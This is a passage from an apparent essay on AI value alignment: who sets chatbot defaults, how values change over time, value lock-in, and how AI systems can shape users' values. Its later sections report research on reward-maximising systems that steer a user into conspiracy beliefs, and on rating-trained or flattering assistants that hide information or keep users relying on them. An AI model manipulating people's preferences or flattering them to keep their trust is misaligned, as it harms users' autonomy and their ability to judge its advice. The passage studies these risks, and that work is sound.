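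Neither document could settle every case in advance, any more than the principles of medical ethics can. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of training comparisons, the principles conflict or favour neither answer. Many of a developer's moral choices are therefore visible only in the model's answers to users, and an auditor who tests the model on a fixed set of old conversations may miss them. To find out how either company treats the daughter, it would be better to send her letter to both chatbots many times, varying the details about her family, than to compare the companies' published rules.

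*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern that developers interpret vague values inconsistently. Based on a review of 172 papers, it defines value alignment as a continuing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. On this view, a company can't finish the work by publishing a document, and someone must be able to object when the company balances those demands badly.

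### What gives a company the authority to decide

Claude's constitution gives Anthropic the final say over Claude because current laws and norms make the company responsible for it. It does not claim that Anthropic has special wisdom. This responsibility is a sensible reason for Claude not to choose a different overseer for itself, but a weaker reason for users to accept the company's moral choices. A landlord's legal responsibility for his building lets him make many rules about it, but his tenants can still ask whether those rules are fair.

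Users' consent does little to justify the rules a company chooses for its chatbot. Nobody has to use the chatbot, but people consent to very little when they accept terms they haven't read, and competing chatbots are so similar that users have less choice than they seem to. The rules can also affect people who haven't consented to anything, such as her father.

A company's expertise gives it a stronger claim to decide some questions than others. Its engineers know far more than the public about whether a rule will work as intended, but they have no comparable advantage in weighing a career against a father's safety. Moral philosophers may reason about such choices more carefully than most people, but they disagree with one another too.

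Steingrüber and Baum call the resulting problem a "justificatory gap". If people knew which rules were correct, a company could justify its rules by showing that they were correct. Because people are uncertain which rules are correct, or even whether any are, supporters of democratic alignment want to fill the gap with a political justification, in which everyone affected has a say. Gabriel likewise thinks a vote can add something to a good argument, because it shows that people have actually endorsed a principle.

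The strength of this case depends on what the AI system does. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for democratic control is that it prevents illegitimate coercion. Its supporters would have to show that AI systems can coerce their users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, and that a democratic process could justify it but experts could not. A chatbot that asks the daughter a question she finds irrelevant hardly coerces her, but a system that decided whether her father kept his home help would have real power over him. Gabriel also suggests that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful AI, while systems that make decisions for a whole country may need public endorsement.

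In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that where the norms of justice apply to AI, a system must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to its effects on the worst-off. These requirements would demand much more of the city with one care-home place than of a company whose chatbot suggests recipes. The city can also meet the standard more easily, because it has elections, courts and public meetings, while a worldwide company's users live in different countries and have no such institutions in common.

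A vote would still leave some objections. If 60% of a chatbot's users voted that it should tell daughters to stay at home, the other 40% could fairly ask why the majority's view of family life should govern their private conversations. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and favour combining the two, with safeguards against a monopoly in AI. For a chatbot, this might mean that experts check its claims about home care, members of many communities help choose its defaults, and an independent body hears complaints. If one company controlled all three groups, it would still be judging its own work.

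The company could most easily defend giving the daughter something like answer B, with accurate information about home care added. The 25 raters who want direct advice could ask for it. The company needs only modest authority to set this default, because she can ignore the reply or change how the chatbot answers her. It would need a much stronger justification for an agent that reported her to social services for leaving two frail parents alone, because the report could send a stranger to her parents' home even if no one in the family had asked for a visit.

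## How values change, and which values a long-lived system should follow

Suppose the company adopts answer B as its default and still uses it in twenty years. By then the parents' congregation may no longer expect daughters to stay at home. Before the company changes the default to suit the congregation, it should find out what has changed, because people can revise a moral judgment without changing their values.

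### Five kinds of change

A community can acquire a new value. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, give the example of sustainability. The term dates from 1713, when it applied to replanting German forests, but it became a general standard for judging economic development only in the late twentieth century. By then, industry had caused worldwide problems that older standards such as efficiency and safety did not cover.

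A community can also keep the same values but change how it weighs them. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Change and Technological Design* that car designers used to concentrate on protecting the people inside the car and now pay more attention to pedestrians and cyclists.

In other cases people reinterpret an old value, as Moor noticed with privacy. When Google tested Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, it assured wearers that they would control their data. The people around them still felt watched, even when the camera was off, so they meant more by privacy than control over data.

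A norm can change while the value behind it stays the same. The European Union's ban on battery cages for hens, for example, may only have made the requirements stricter, without Europeans caring more about animals than before or understanding animal welfare differently.

Finally, a practice may change because people learn a new fact. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, recalls that good hosts used to offer their guests cigarettes. A host who would never do that today may be just as hospitable, but knows that smoking damages the lungs.

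All five could happen in the congregation:

| Kind of change | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| New value | Members begin to care whether a daughter has work of her own, which nobody had thought important |
| New weighting | They always cared about her work, and now rank it above living nearby |
| New reading | They decide that paying for good care is a way of honouring one's parents |
| New norm | They still want parents to be safe, but expect children to install an alarm instead of moving in |
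| New factual belief | They learn that frail people do as well with paid carers as with relatives |

If a survey found that fewer members thought daughters should stay, any of these changes could explain it. The company should respond differently to each. If members have only changed their minds about paid care, for instance, the company should check whether they are right before changing anything.

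These categories differ slightly from the taxonomy that van de Poel proposed in *Design for value change* (2018). Van der Weij and colleagues, who build on that taxonomy, add a separate kind of change, in which an existing value becomes relevant to a technology. Their example is health, which became relevant to wind turbines when studies found that the noise harmed people living nearby. But people had always valued health, and they learned a fact about turbines from the studies.

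It can be hard to tell whether a value is new, reinterpreted, or just applied in a new setting. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, could have Google remove links to old newspaper notices about his debts. Van de Poel and Kudina treat this "right to be forgotten" as the reinterpretation of an older value. They admit that one could also call it a new value, or an old one in a new setting, because British law has let people leave some criminal convictions behind since 1974. Explainability is also hard to classify. In a summary of the paper, van de Poel describes explainability as a new value that arose because machine learning is opaque, while Ratti thinks it reduces to older principles.

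### How technology changes morality

Technomoral change is change in moral norms, values or concepts that a technology helps to cause. According to Swierstra, morality consists mostly of routines that people follow without noticing. For example, someone who has to think carefully about whether to murder an annoying colleague has already gone wrong. A new technology can unsettle a routine and lead people to argue about it openly. If they reach agreement, they settle into a new routine. In the Netherlands, the contraceptive pill helped to unsettle the rule that sex belonged in marriage and was for having children. A few decades later, most people there accepted sex before marriage and planned when to have children.

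Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, identify six ways in which this happens:

1. A technology adds options. Once parents can test an embryo for a severe disability, others may ask them to justify declining the test.
2. It changes what an option costs. Effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and with it one reason for the taboo on sex before marriage.
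3. It makes new relationships possible, for instance with people in distant countries or with robots.
4. It changes what people in a relationship expect of each other. Employers who can email their staff at any hour may begin to expect an answer.
5. It shifts the balance of power. A tenant with a camera phone can prove what the landlord said.
6. It changes how people see a situation. Television pictures of a famine can make distant strangers seem like people one ought to help.

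The list concerns what people believe and do. Danaher and Sætra take no view on whether moral truth itself ever changes.

The first mechanism is especially important because people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. A person who can't swim has no duty to dive in after a drowning child, but may acquire one by learning to swim. New technology can therefore create new duties without any change in moral theory. Swierstra expects people to keep arguing about new technologies in terms of consequences, duties and virtues, although they may change their views about who counts morally and which questions are urgent.

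Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, object that unsettled routines do not fully explain why some technologies cause so much moral turmoil. People sometimes exchange one routine for another with little fuss, as when they move to a new country. A technology can also cause an uproar before anyone has used it. And the result may be several groups with different norms instead of one new routine. They think the explanation also needs moral uncertainty, in which people no longer know which values apply to a case, or how.

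### How the ventilator changed the definition of death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a doctor could pronounce a patient dead once the heart and breathing had stopped for good. The brain failed within minutes, so it made no practical difference which organ's failure counted as death. Mechanical ventilators spread through hospitals from the 1950s. By pushing air into the lungs, they could keep the heart beating for days or longer in a patient whose brain had been destroyed. In 1959 two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described this condition as a state beyond coma.

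The old routine left doctors unsure whether switching off such a patient's ventilator would be killing him or merely ending a useless treatment, and whether they could take his organs for transplant. An organ is in better condition if blood is still flowing through it, but a surgeon who removed a living patient's heart would be killing him. The question about organs became urgent in December 1967, when Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, in Cape Town.

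In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat the permanent loss of all brain function as death. Doctors were to check that the patient did not respond, move, breathe unaided or show reflexes, and then repeat the tests at least a day later. The committee argued that patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and that the old definition could cause controversy over obtaining organs. In 1981 American lawyers drafted a model law under which a person is dead if either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. Most states adopted it or something similar.

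*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) uses brain death to show that the moral effects of a technology can depend on the concepts people have for describing it. The ventilator could keep a patient's body going, but doctors needed the concept of brain death before they could regard the patient as a corpse with a beating heart. Surgeons still accepted that they must not kill one patient to save another, and still wanted to save as many as they could. They changed the concept of death, which determined when the rule against killing applied.

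It is less clear whether they had discovered something about death or adopted a convenient definition. Defenders of the new definition say that without a brain, the body is no longer an organism that works as a whole. Critics reply that some bodies have healed wounds after brain death, and that a few have sustained a pregnancy. The committee's remark about organs strengthens the suspicion that the definition was chosen for convenience, though a useful definition can also be correct.

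Agreement on brain death was never complete. When Japan legalised transplants from brain-dead donors in 1997, it required the donor's written consent and the family's approval. New Jersey lets people reject brain death on religious grounds, so a patient whom doctors would declare dead in Pennsylvania may still be legally alive in New Jersey. This fits the third objection that Nickel and colleagues raise, since two norms now coexist.

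### How fast values move

Social scientists disagree about how quickly values change. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) reports that Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures, thought values typically took fifty to a hundred years to change, unless something extreme happened. Ronald Inglehart, who long directed the World Values Survey, thought people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found faster changes. For example, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people gave more weight to health and safety relative to privacy and democracy, but this shift partly reversed later.

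American opinion on same-sex marriage has changed unusually fast. In a 1996 Gallup poll, 27% of adults thought the law should recognise such marriages. Support first reached a majority in 2011, at 53%, and peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023. In May 2025 it was 68%.

Generational replacement can't easily explain a rise of 41 points in 29 years. Suppose, generously, that half of the adult population was replaced in that time by people coming of age or arriving from abroad. If nobody else changed their mind, the newcomers would have to be 82 points more supportive than the people they replaced. Many Americans must therefore have changed their views.

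The small decline since 2023 is within the poll's margin of error of about four points, but the gap between the parties has grown. Support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while 88% of Democrats were in favour. The poll doesn't show which kind of change occurred. Some people may have begun to give equality more weight against tradition, others may have reinterpreted what marriage is for, and others may have learned that a cousin was gay and dropped a false belief about gay people.

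In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022. On average, countries' values moved further apart over that period. The divergence was greatest for values concerning tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality can be justified, and was especially marked between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Geographical neighbours, however, became more alike.

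Countries can diverge while moving in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rose from 30% to 80% in one country and from 10% to 20% in another, the gap would grow from 20 points to 60. Countries also joined the survey at different times, and what people tell an interviewer may not match how they would treat a divorced sister. Still, the results are bad news for a developer who hopes that the world's communities will soon agree, making defaults easier to choose. They also suggest that a default could be out of date in one country while it still suited another.

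### Archimedes and his machine

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine that the mathematician Archimedes had built a long-lasting thinking machine with a fixed version of the moral code of ancient Greece. One can set out the lesson in four steps:

1. Greek morality contained serious errors, such as the acceptance of slavery, which most Greeks could not see.
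2. A lasting machine with a fixed Greek code would have gone on acting on those errors long after people recognised them.
3. Present morality probably also contains serious errors that most people cannot see.
4. Therefore nobody should give a lasting and powerful machine a fixed version of present morality.

The danger is value lock-in, where a system or institution keeps values fixed and so makes them hard to revise. Some researchers have modelled this mathematically.

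A relativist would object to calling Greek morality mistaken. Someone who accepts that it was mistaken may still doubt how much this shows about present morality. The Greeks also believed that people should care for their children and not murder their neighbours, and those beliefs have lasted. So the argument gives reason to expect some errors in our present moral beliefs, but it doesn't show that all of them are equally doubtful.

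Archimedes should worry about a machine whose values can get worse, as well as one whose values can't improve. If someone in Berlin had built a machine in 1928 that upheld the rights in the Weimar constitution, it would have behaved far better ten years later than one that had followed its society's changing values. Changing a machine's moral code at random wouldn't help, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out, because most random changes are foolish. Archimedes needs a machine that can accept good changes and resist bad ones, although he doesn't know in advance which are which.

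### Following present values

A developer could have the system follow whatever people value at the time. A machine that did this in Archimedes' day would have accepted slavery, but only until society rejected it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that AI systems should adapt like this because a fixed objective may fail as social norms and regulations change.

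This requires the developer to know what people value now. People's behaviour can be misleading because they make temporary compromises. In one of Tzeng and Dignum's examples, an employee who values honesty agrees to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. A system that learned from this episode alone might conclude that she had stopped caring about honesty.

A community's visible norms can also differ from what its members privately want. Van de Poel describes what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm because each thinks the others approve of it, although most privately dislike it. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting, which is more common than support for it in several countries. If every family in the congregation privately thought the daughter should go, but believed the others would condemn her, a system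 that followed the visible norm would help preserve a rule that no family wanted.

Developers can prepare for change even if they can't predict it. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend designs that people can adjust, designs that people can use in more than one way, and designs that remain acceptable under different values. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* gives an example of the second. A granddaughter feels uncomfortable about monitoring her grandmother with a wearable device, but later comes to value the reassurance and uses the same device to check on her often.

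The third strategy, which they call value robustness, is to choose the design with the best average score across several sets of values. Suppose a reply that encourages the daughter to go scores 9 out of 10 by today's values, but 4 and 2 by two sets of values that might replace them. A reply that first asks what she wants scores 7 by all three. The first reply averages 5 and the second averages 7, so the strategy favors the second. The result depends on which future values the developer includes, and Archimedes might not have thought to include those of a world without slaves.

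It isn't obvious that present values should have such priority, even within one life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2019) asks how someone should decide when she knows her values will change. He treats her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and has her take a weighted average of what they value. Suppose the daughter now values going at 9 and staying at 5. At eighteen she would have valued them at 4 and 8, and at fifty she will value them at 3 and 8. If her past, present and future selves have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, staying scores 6.5 and going scores 6.2. If she moves 0.1 of weight from her past self to her present one, going scores 6.7 and staying scores 6.2.

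So the answer depends heavily on the weights. Pettigrew thinks past selves can deserve some weight, partly because later selves benefit from their sacrifices. Her choice may also affect her future values. If she leaves, she may come to prize independence, and if she stays, she may come to prize loyalty. The scores for leaving and staying would then come from two different future selves, each of whom might be glad of the choice that produced her.

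Pettigrew's approach is harder to apply to a society than to one person. A person has to live with all her choices, but the dead do not have to live with a chatbot's defaults, and nobody can ask the unborn what they will value. The approach still gives developers a reason not to treat this year's opinion as the only one that matters.

### Following what people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this their extrapolated volition. For example, Fred might ask for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but disappoint him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to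 apply this reasoning to humanity as a whole, and to act on the result only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

This would give Archimedes' machine a way to escape Greek errors. If Archimedes had fully understood what slaves' lives were like, he might have wanted to end slavery, and the machine could have worked towards abolition long before most Greeks would have agreed.

Fred's case is easy because he already wants the diamond. Working out what the congregation would want after a thousand years of reflection is much harder. The members might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, or might never agree at all. Someone also has to decide which imagined circumstances are ideal, and Van de Poel notes that this decision is itself value-laden. One developer may think the members would reason best alone and free from tradition, while another may favor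 having them reason as a group, with their scriptures. The two developers would then attribute different extrapolated wishes to the same people.

We also can't check extrapolated wishes by asking the people who would hold them, because those people don't exist. If a system overruled the daughter and told her that a wiser version of herself would have agreed, she couldn't prove it wrong. Extrapolation is safer when it's used to make suggestions. The chatbot could tell her something about home care that might change her mind, and then see whether it did.

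### Fixing a core and revising the rest

A developer could instead fix a few values permanently and let everything else change, as the German constitution of 1949 does. Under Article 79(3), no amendment may abolish democracy or affect the principle that human dignity is inviolable. Its drafters had seen a legislature hand its powers to a dictator and wanted to make some changes impossible even for a large majority.

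However, the people who choose the core may build their own errors into it. The American constitution of 1787 also protected some clauses from amendment, including one that prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. If Archimedes had chosen a fixed core for his machine, he might well have included a master's right to own slaves.

A core is less dangerous if it protects people's ability to find and correct mistakes. Freedom to criticise is a good candidate, because people can use it to discover that they are wrong about other things. Another candidate is a rule that the system must not deceive its users about the arguments against its own defaults. These rules aren't neutral, since some communities think certain criticism should be a crime, but without them a community will find it harder to notice its mistakes.

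The remaining possibility is to specify how people may change the system's values, and to leave the values themselves open. Amending the American constitution normally requires two-thirds of each house of Congress to propose a change and three-quarters of the states to approve it. Any 13 of the 50 states can therefore block an amendment. This protects the constitution from a passing mood, such as the early reaction to Covid-19, but it makes real errors slow to correct. If a simple majority could change everything overnight, errors could be corrected quickly, but a passing mood could also rewrite the constitution.

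How well a procedure works also depends on who takes part in it. Enslaved people and most women had no vote on the American constitution. If Archimedes had given the citizens of Syracuse the power to revise his machine's code every ten years, the slaves would still have had to wait for their owners to change their minds. The procedure would have worked better if it had included everyone the machine affected.

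A procedure with a small fixed core seems the best of these answers for a powerful system. It doesn't require developers to know the moral truth or predict what idealised people would want, and if a society is getting worse, it offers more protection than following present values. For a chatbot's ordinary defaults, following present values is usually enough, because mistakes can be corrected quickly and users can ignore the advice.

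### Telling progress from drift

Any procedure for revising values will sometimes change them for the worse, so the people who use it need a way to judge the changes. Van de Poel says a change may be progress, regress or morally neutral, or people may not know enough to tell. The last case is common with new technologies, because nobody yet has the experience needed to judge them.

For a realist, progress means that people's values come closer to the moral truth. A realist counts the abolition of slavery as progress because slavery had always been wrong. Immanuel Kant worried that if morality itself could change, people might justly be condemned now for doing what had once been their duty. A realist can avoid this problem by saying that only beliefs about morality change. A realist can also blame an ancient slaveholder less than a modern one, because the modern one had every chance to know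 better.

Moral realists cannot compare present values with the moral truth directly, and neither can anyone else, but people can look at how a change came about. If the congregation changed its mind after listening to daughters who had stayed and daughters who had left, that is some evidence of progress. It may only have drifted if a care-home chain's clever advertising campaign changed its mind. By the same test, it counts against a change if it happens to suit the people who promoted it, for the reasons Enoch gives.

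An anti-realist can't explain progress by appealing to independent moral truths. One option is to say instead that values are whatever people would desire under the right conditions, including concern for one another. Van de Poel discusses the philosopher Graham Oddie's idea that people who care about each other keep adjusting their desires until they all want the same thing. But agreement alone is a poor sign of progress, because if one member of the group is an egoist who cares only about himself, he never adjusts, and everyone else may end up wanting what he wants.

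Van de Poel and Kudina offer a different account, based on the American philosopher John Dewey. They regard values as tools that people use to deal with moral problems and that they test and revise through experience. On this view, a change is an improvement if the new value deals better with the problem that prompted it. One can object that slaveholders whose slaves rebelled also had a problem, and that more brutal overseers might have solved it for them. A defender would have to insist that a solution work for everyone involved, including the slaves. This requirement is reasonable, but it already assumes that the slaves count equally.

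In practice, a realist and an anti-realist could often agree about the congregation. Both would ask whether its members had learned something true, had heard from the people affected, and could explain the change without hiding anything. They would disagree about why these signs matter. The realist thinks they are evidence of a moral truth, while the anti-realist may think that progress just means changing in this way.

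Whether anyone intended the change also matters less. As Nickel and colleagues explain, Robert Baker uses the term "moral drift" for changes that no reformers bring about. Such drift can be for the better. If sons gradually began to do more of the caring because they worked from home, their sisters might reasonably call it progress, even though nobody had campaigned for it.

### Institutions that outlive their founders

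People have long had to decide what to do when an institution outlives its founders' values. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left money for a school for poor, white, orphan boys. The school excluded Black boys until 1968, when it admitted them after years of protests and a federal court ruling. For well over a century, its trustees kept following Girard's instructions, so the school did roughly what Archimedes' machine would have done.

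Charity law applies a modest version of extrapolated volition when a donor's purpose has become impossible to carry out. A court may redirect the money to a similar purpose. A fund for the victims of a disease that no longer exists might go to patients with a related disease, as the donor would probably have wished. Courts traditionally used this power sparingly, which limited the damage if they guessed wrong.

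Judges also have to decide how to read old constitutions. The American Bill of Rights of 1791 forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1958 Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote, in an opinion that only three of the other eight Supreme Court justices joined, that the words take their meaning from society's evolving standards of decency. The court later adopted this approach, and in 2005 used it to forbid executing people for crimes they committed before turning 18. Some judges objected that the words should keep their original meaning until the people amend them. Both sides accepted that society's values could change but disagreed about who had the authority to update the law.

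The problem of time is old, and a long-lived AI system would differ mainly in how it carried out its instructions. Girard's wishes had force only while trustees were willing to obey them, and each new generation of trustees could refuse. A machine could keep applying its makers' values exactly, without relying on people who might reconsider them.

Today's chatbots are closer to the opposite extreme. Companies often replace their models within a year or two, and can change a default for millions of users in an afternoon without a vote. Anthropic says it expects to revise Claude's constitution, and OpenAI has already revised its Model Spec. If either company changed what its chatbot tells daughters with ageing parents, most users would never know. Both companies could do what legislatures usually do and publish a proposed change, with the reasons for it, before it takes effect, so that people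 have time to object.

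## When an AI system influences the values it is meant to follow

People will judge any change to the chatbot by the values they hold at the time, and the chatbot may have helped to form those values. Suppose that after twenty years with answer B as the default, the parents' congregation has come to think each daughter should do what matters most to her, and nine in ten members tell the company they approve of the default.

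They may have thought hard about family duty and changed their minds for good reasons. But they have spent twenty years reading replies that begin with a question about what they want. If those replies produced the approval, the company's evidence is circular, because the chatbot matches values it helped create. A default of telling every daughter to stay might have won as much approval in the same way. So a system's agreement with people's later values doesn't show that the system has served those people.

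### Satisfying Bob by changing him

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In this model, preferences can change, including through the system's own actions. A person scores each action by the preferences they hold at the time, so they can score the same action badly now and well later.

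In one example, an AI system repeatedly decides whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first day of them −100. But they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later day of them +100. If a day without them scores zero, showing them every day gives a total of +100 after three days and +800 after ten, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's daily scores will convert him. He ends up truly satisfied, although he didn't want this to happen before he was converted.

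Recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period work much like this, because they value each click by the user's preferences at the time. Training a chatbot on ratings creates a related problem. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the training can reward an answer that persuades them through flattery or by hiding information.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a developer might use instead of a fixed set of preferences, and find a weakness in each:

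| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later scores outweigh his first one |
| The person at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing, so converting him pays even if the system has only one day |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one |
| The person he would have become without the system | The system can't help him to improve on that |
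| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves his preferences to develop as they would have without it | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| A version of him that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version of him, each of whom must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Bob's two selves disagree so much that only doing nothing qualifies |

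An AI system judged by a person's starting preferences can still change him in ways he comes to regret, even though this standard looks safest. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and he then hates the life. Asking people for their preferences again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because someone who has become a conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories.

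The scores can't show whether a change was a good one. Suppose a boy hates his first weeks of piano lessons and later loves to play. His scores could be the same as Bob's, but most people would praise the piano teacher and condemn the system. They would point out that the teacher told him the truth, that his parents knew what she was doing, and that he could eventually quit. Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same mathematics can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable. Their model makes the problem precise, but a developer still needs ordinary ideas about honesty and manipulation to resolve it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone whose preferences change.

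### How far AI systems change opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether a language model's slant affects the people who write with it. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their text. It ran on GPT-3, a model now several generations old, and hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

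People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the slant still affected those who spent four to six minutes writing.

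Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect was small but real, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The larger shift would move someone from the middle of a typical group to above about 59% of it. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

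The survey followed within minutes, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues gave the assistant a strong slant and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Beliefs about what people owe their parents may be much harder to change. The experiment also doesn't show that a machine has more influence than a person would, because no group received the same suggestions from a human partner.

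*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two experiments with a later generation of models. Salvi and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the other person. This figure doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

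Costello's participants went in the opposite direction from Bob, which shows that influence can also do good. But people can change an opinion without changing their values, as the congregation would if it merely learned something new about paid carers. The conspiracy theories in Costello's study were beliefs about facts. Whether social media is good for society is partly a question of values, but some of Jakesch's participants may have changed their answers only because the assistant mentioned benefits or drawbacks they hadn't considered. The evidence that AI systems can change opinions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can change what people care about most.

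### An assistant that holds its user back

A system can also affect people's values by slowing down their development. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study this danger in a model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. The model describes three things as points in a space of possible values:

- V is what the user values now.
- M is the assistant's picture of what she values.
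- E is the set of values that would serve her best in her present surroundings.

Suppose the daughter took the job, and her assistant learned in those years that she puts her career first. Later, good carers become scarce, and families who live close together cope better than others. In the model, E has moved towards living nearby. She gradually learns this from experience, while her assistant goes on advising the woman it knew before. Two equations describe what happens in each step of time:

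change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The first equation says that two forces act on her values. The assistant pulls them towards its picture of her, with strength α, and her own experience pulls them towards E, with strength w. The second says that the assistant keeps correcting its picture of her at a learning rate λ. (The full simulations also include random changes and the influence of her friends.)

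Now suppose E moves by v in each step. Eventually V and M also move by v in each step, but they stay behind E. M moves by v only if λ(V − M) = v, so the assistant's picture stays v/λ behind the user. This gap pulls her back by αv/λ in each step. Her own learning has to make up for that pull and still move her forward by v, so w times her lag behind E must equal v + αv/λ. Her lag is therefore (α + λ)v/(λw).

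With w at 0.05 and v at 0.002, the standard settings, the formula gives these results:

| Assistant's influence α | Assistant's learning rate λ | User's lag behind E | Assistant's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.004 |

Even without influence from the assistant, the user lags a little because learning takes time. Strong influence makes her lag six times as large. If the assistant learns five times faster, most of the harm from moderate influence disappears. This gives some support to Tzeng and Dignum's advice that AI systems should adapt as values change.

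The last column shows why the user may not notice. Her assistant is only 0.02 behind her whether she is 0.04 or 0.24 behind E, so it seems to understand her equally well either way. In the model, her use of the assistant depends only on the gap between the two of them, and at the standard settings she would use it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

Her lag grows further if she relies on the assistant for news about the world. If half of what she learns reflects the assistant's picture of her instead of E, the lag at moderate influence (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

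These lags do fairly modest harm by the model's measure, which scores how well a set of values serves someone as exp(−2d²), where d is the distance from E. A user with no lag scores 1, one who is 0.04 behind scores 0.997, and one who is 0.24 behind scores 0.89. So when surroundings change slowly, even strong influence makes her only somewhat worse off.

### Sudden change and flattery

A sudden change in E is more dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues ran simulations in which E jumped by 0.8 in a random direction, and counted the steps until the population's average score returned to 90% of its earlier level. The stronger the assistants' influence, the longer recovery took. Recovery was much slower when influence was strong and learning was slow (roughly, α above 0.25 and λ below 0.1).

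In another simulation, E jumped by 1.5 after 30 steps. A population with α at 0.1 was badly affected at first but recovered quickly. A population with α at 0.5 stayed far from E through the end of the simulation at step 150, and its members kept using their assistants heavily.

Tomašev and colleagues describe this second population as trapped, which is a little too strong, since they prove that in their basic model every such gap eventually closes if E stays still. At the standard settings, the two equations imply that a user whom no assistant influences covers half the distance to the new E in about 14 steps, compared with about 25 steps when α is 0.1 and about 80 when it is 0.5. In the last case, she has covered about 63% of the distance by the time the simulation stops. If each step were a month, 80 steps would take more than six years, and people may suffer a good deal during such a long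 delay.

In the model, flattery hides the gap between the user and her assistant. The probability that she uses the assistant is exp(−5(1 − s)g²), where g is the gap and s measures flattery from 0 to almost 1. If the assistant's picture of her is badly out of date, with a gap of 0.5, she would use it about 29% of the time without flattery. With s at 0.8, she would use it about 78% of the time, and it would carry out many more tasks for her according to values she no longer holds. Tomašev and colleagues cite 2025 research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them more prone to flattery.

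In the basic model, though, flattery doesn't slow the change in her values, because the equation for V doesn't include how often she uses the assistant. The assistant would pull her values backwards just as strongly if she had stopped using it, which can't be right. In a better model, its influence would depend on how often she uses it, and flattery would do more harm than in the basic model.

### What the model takes for granted

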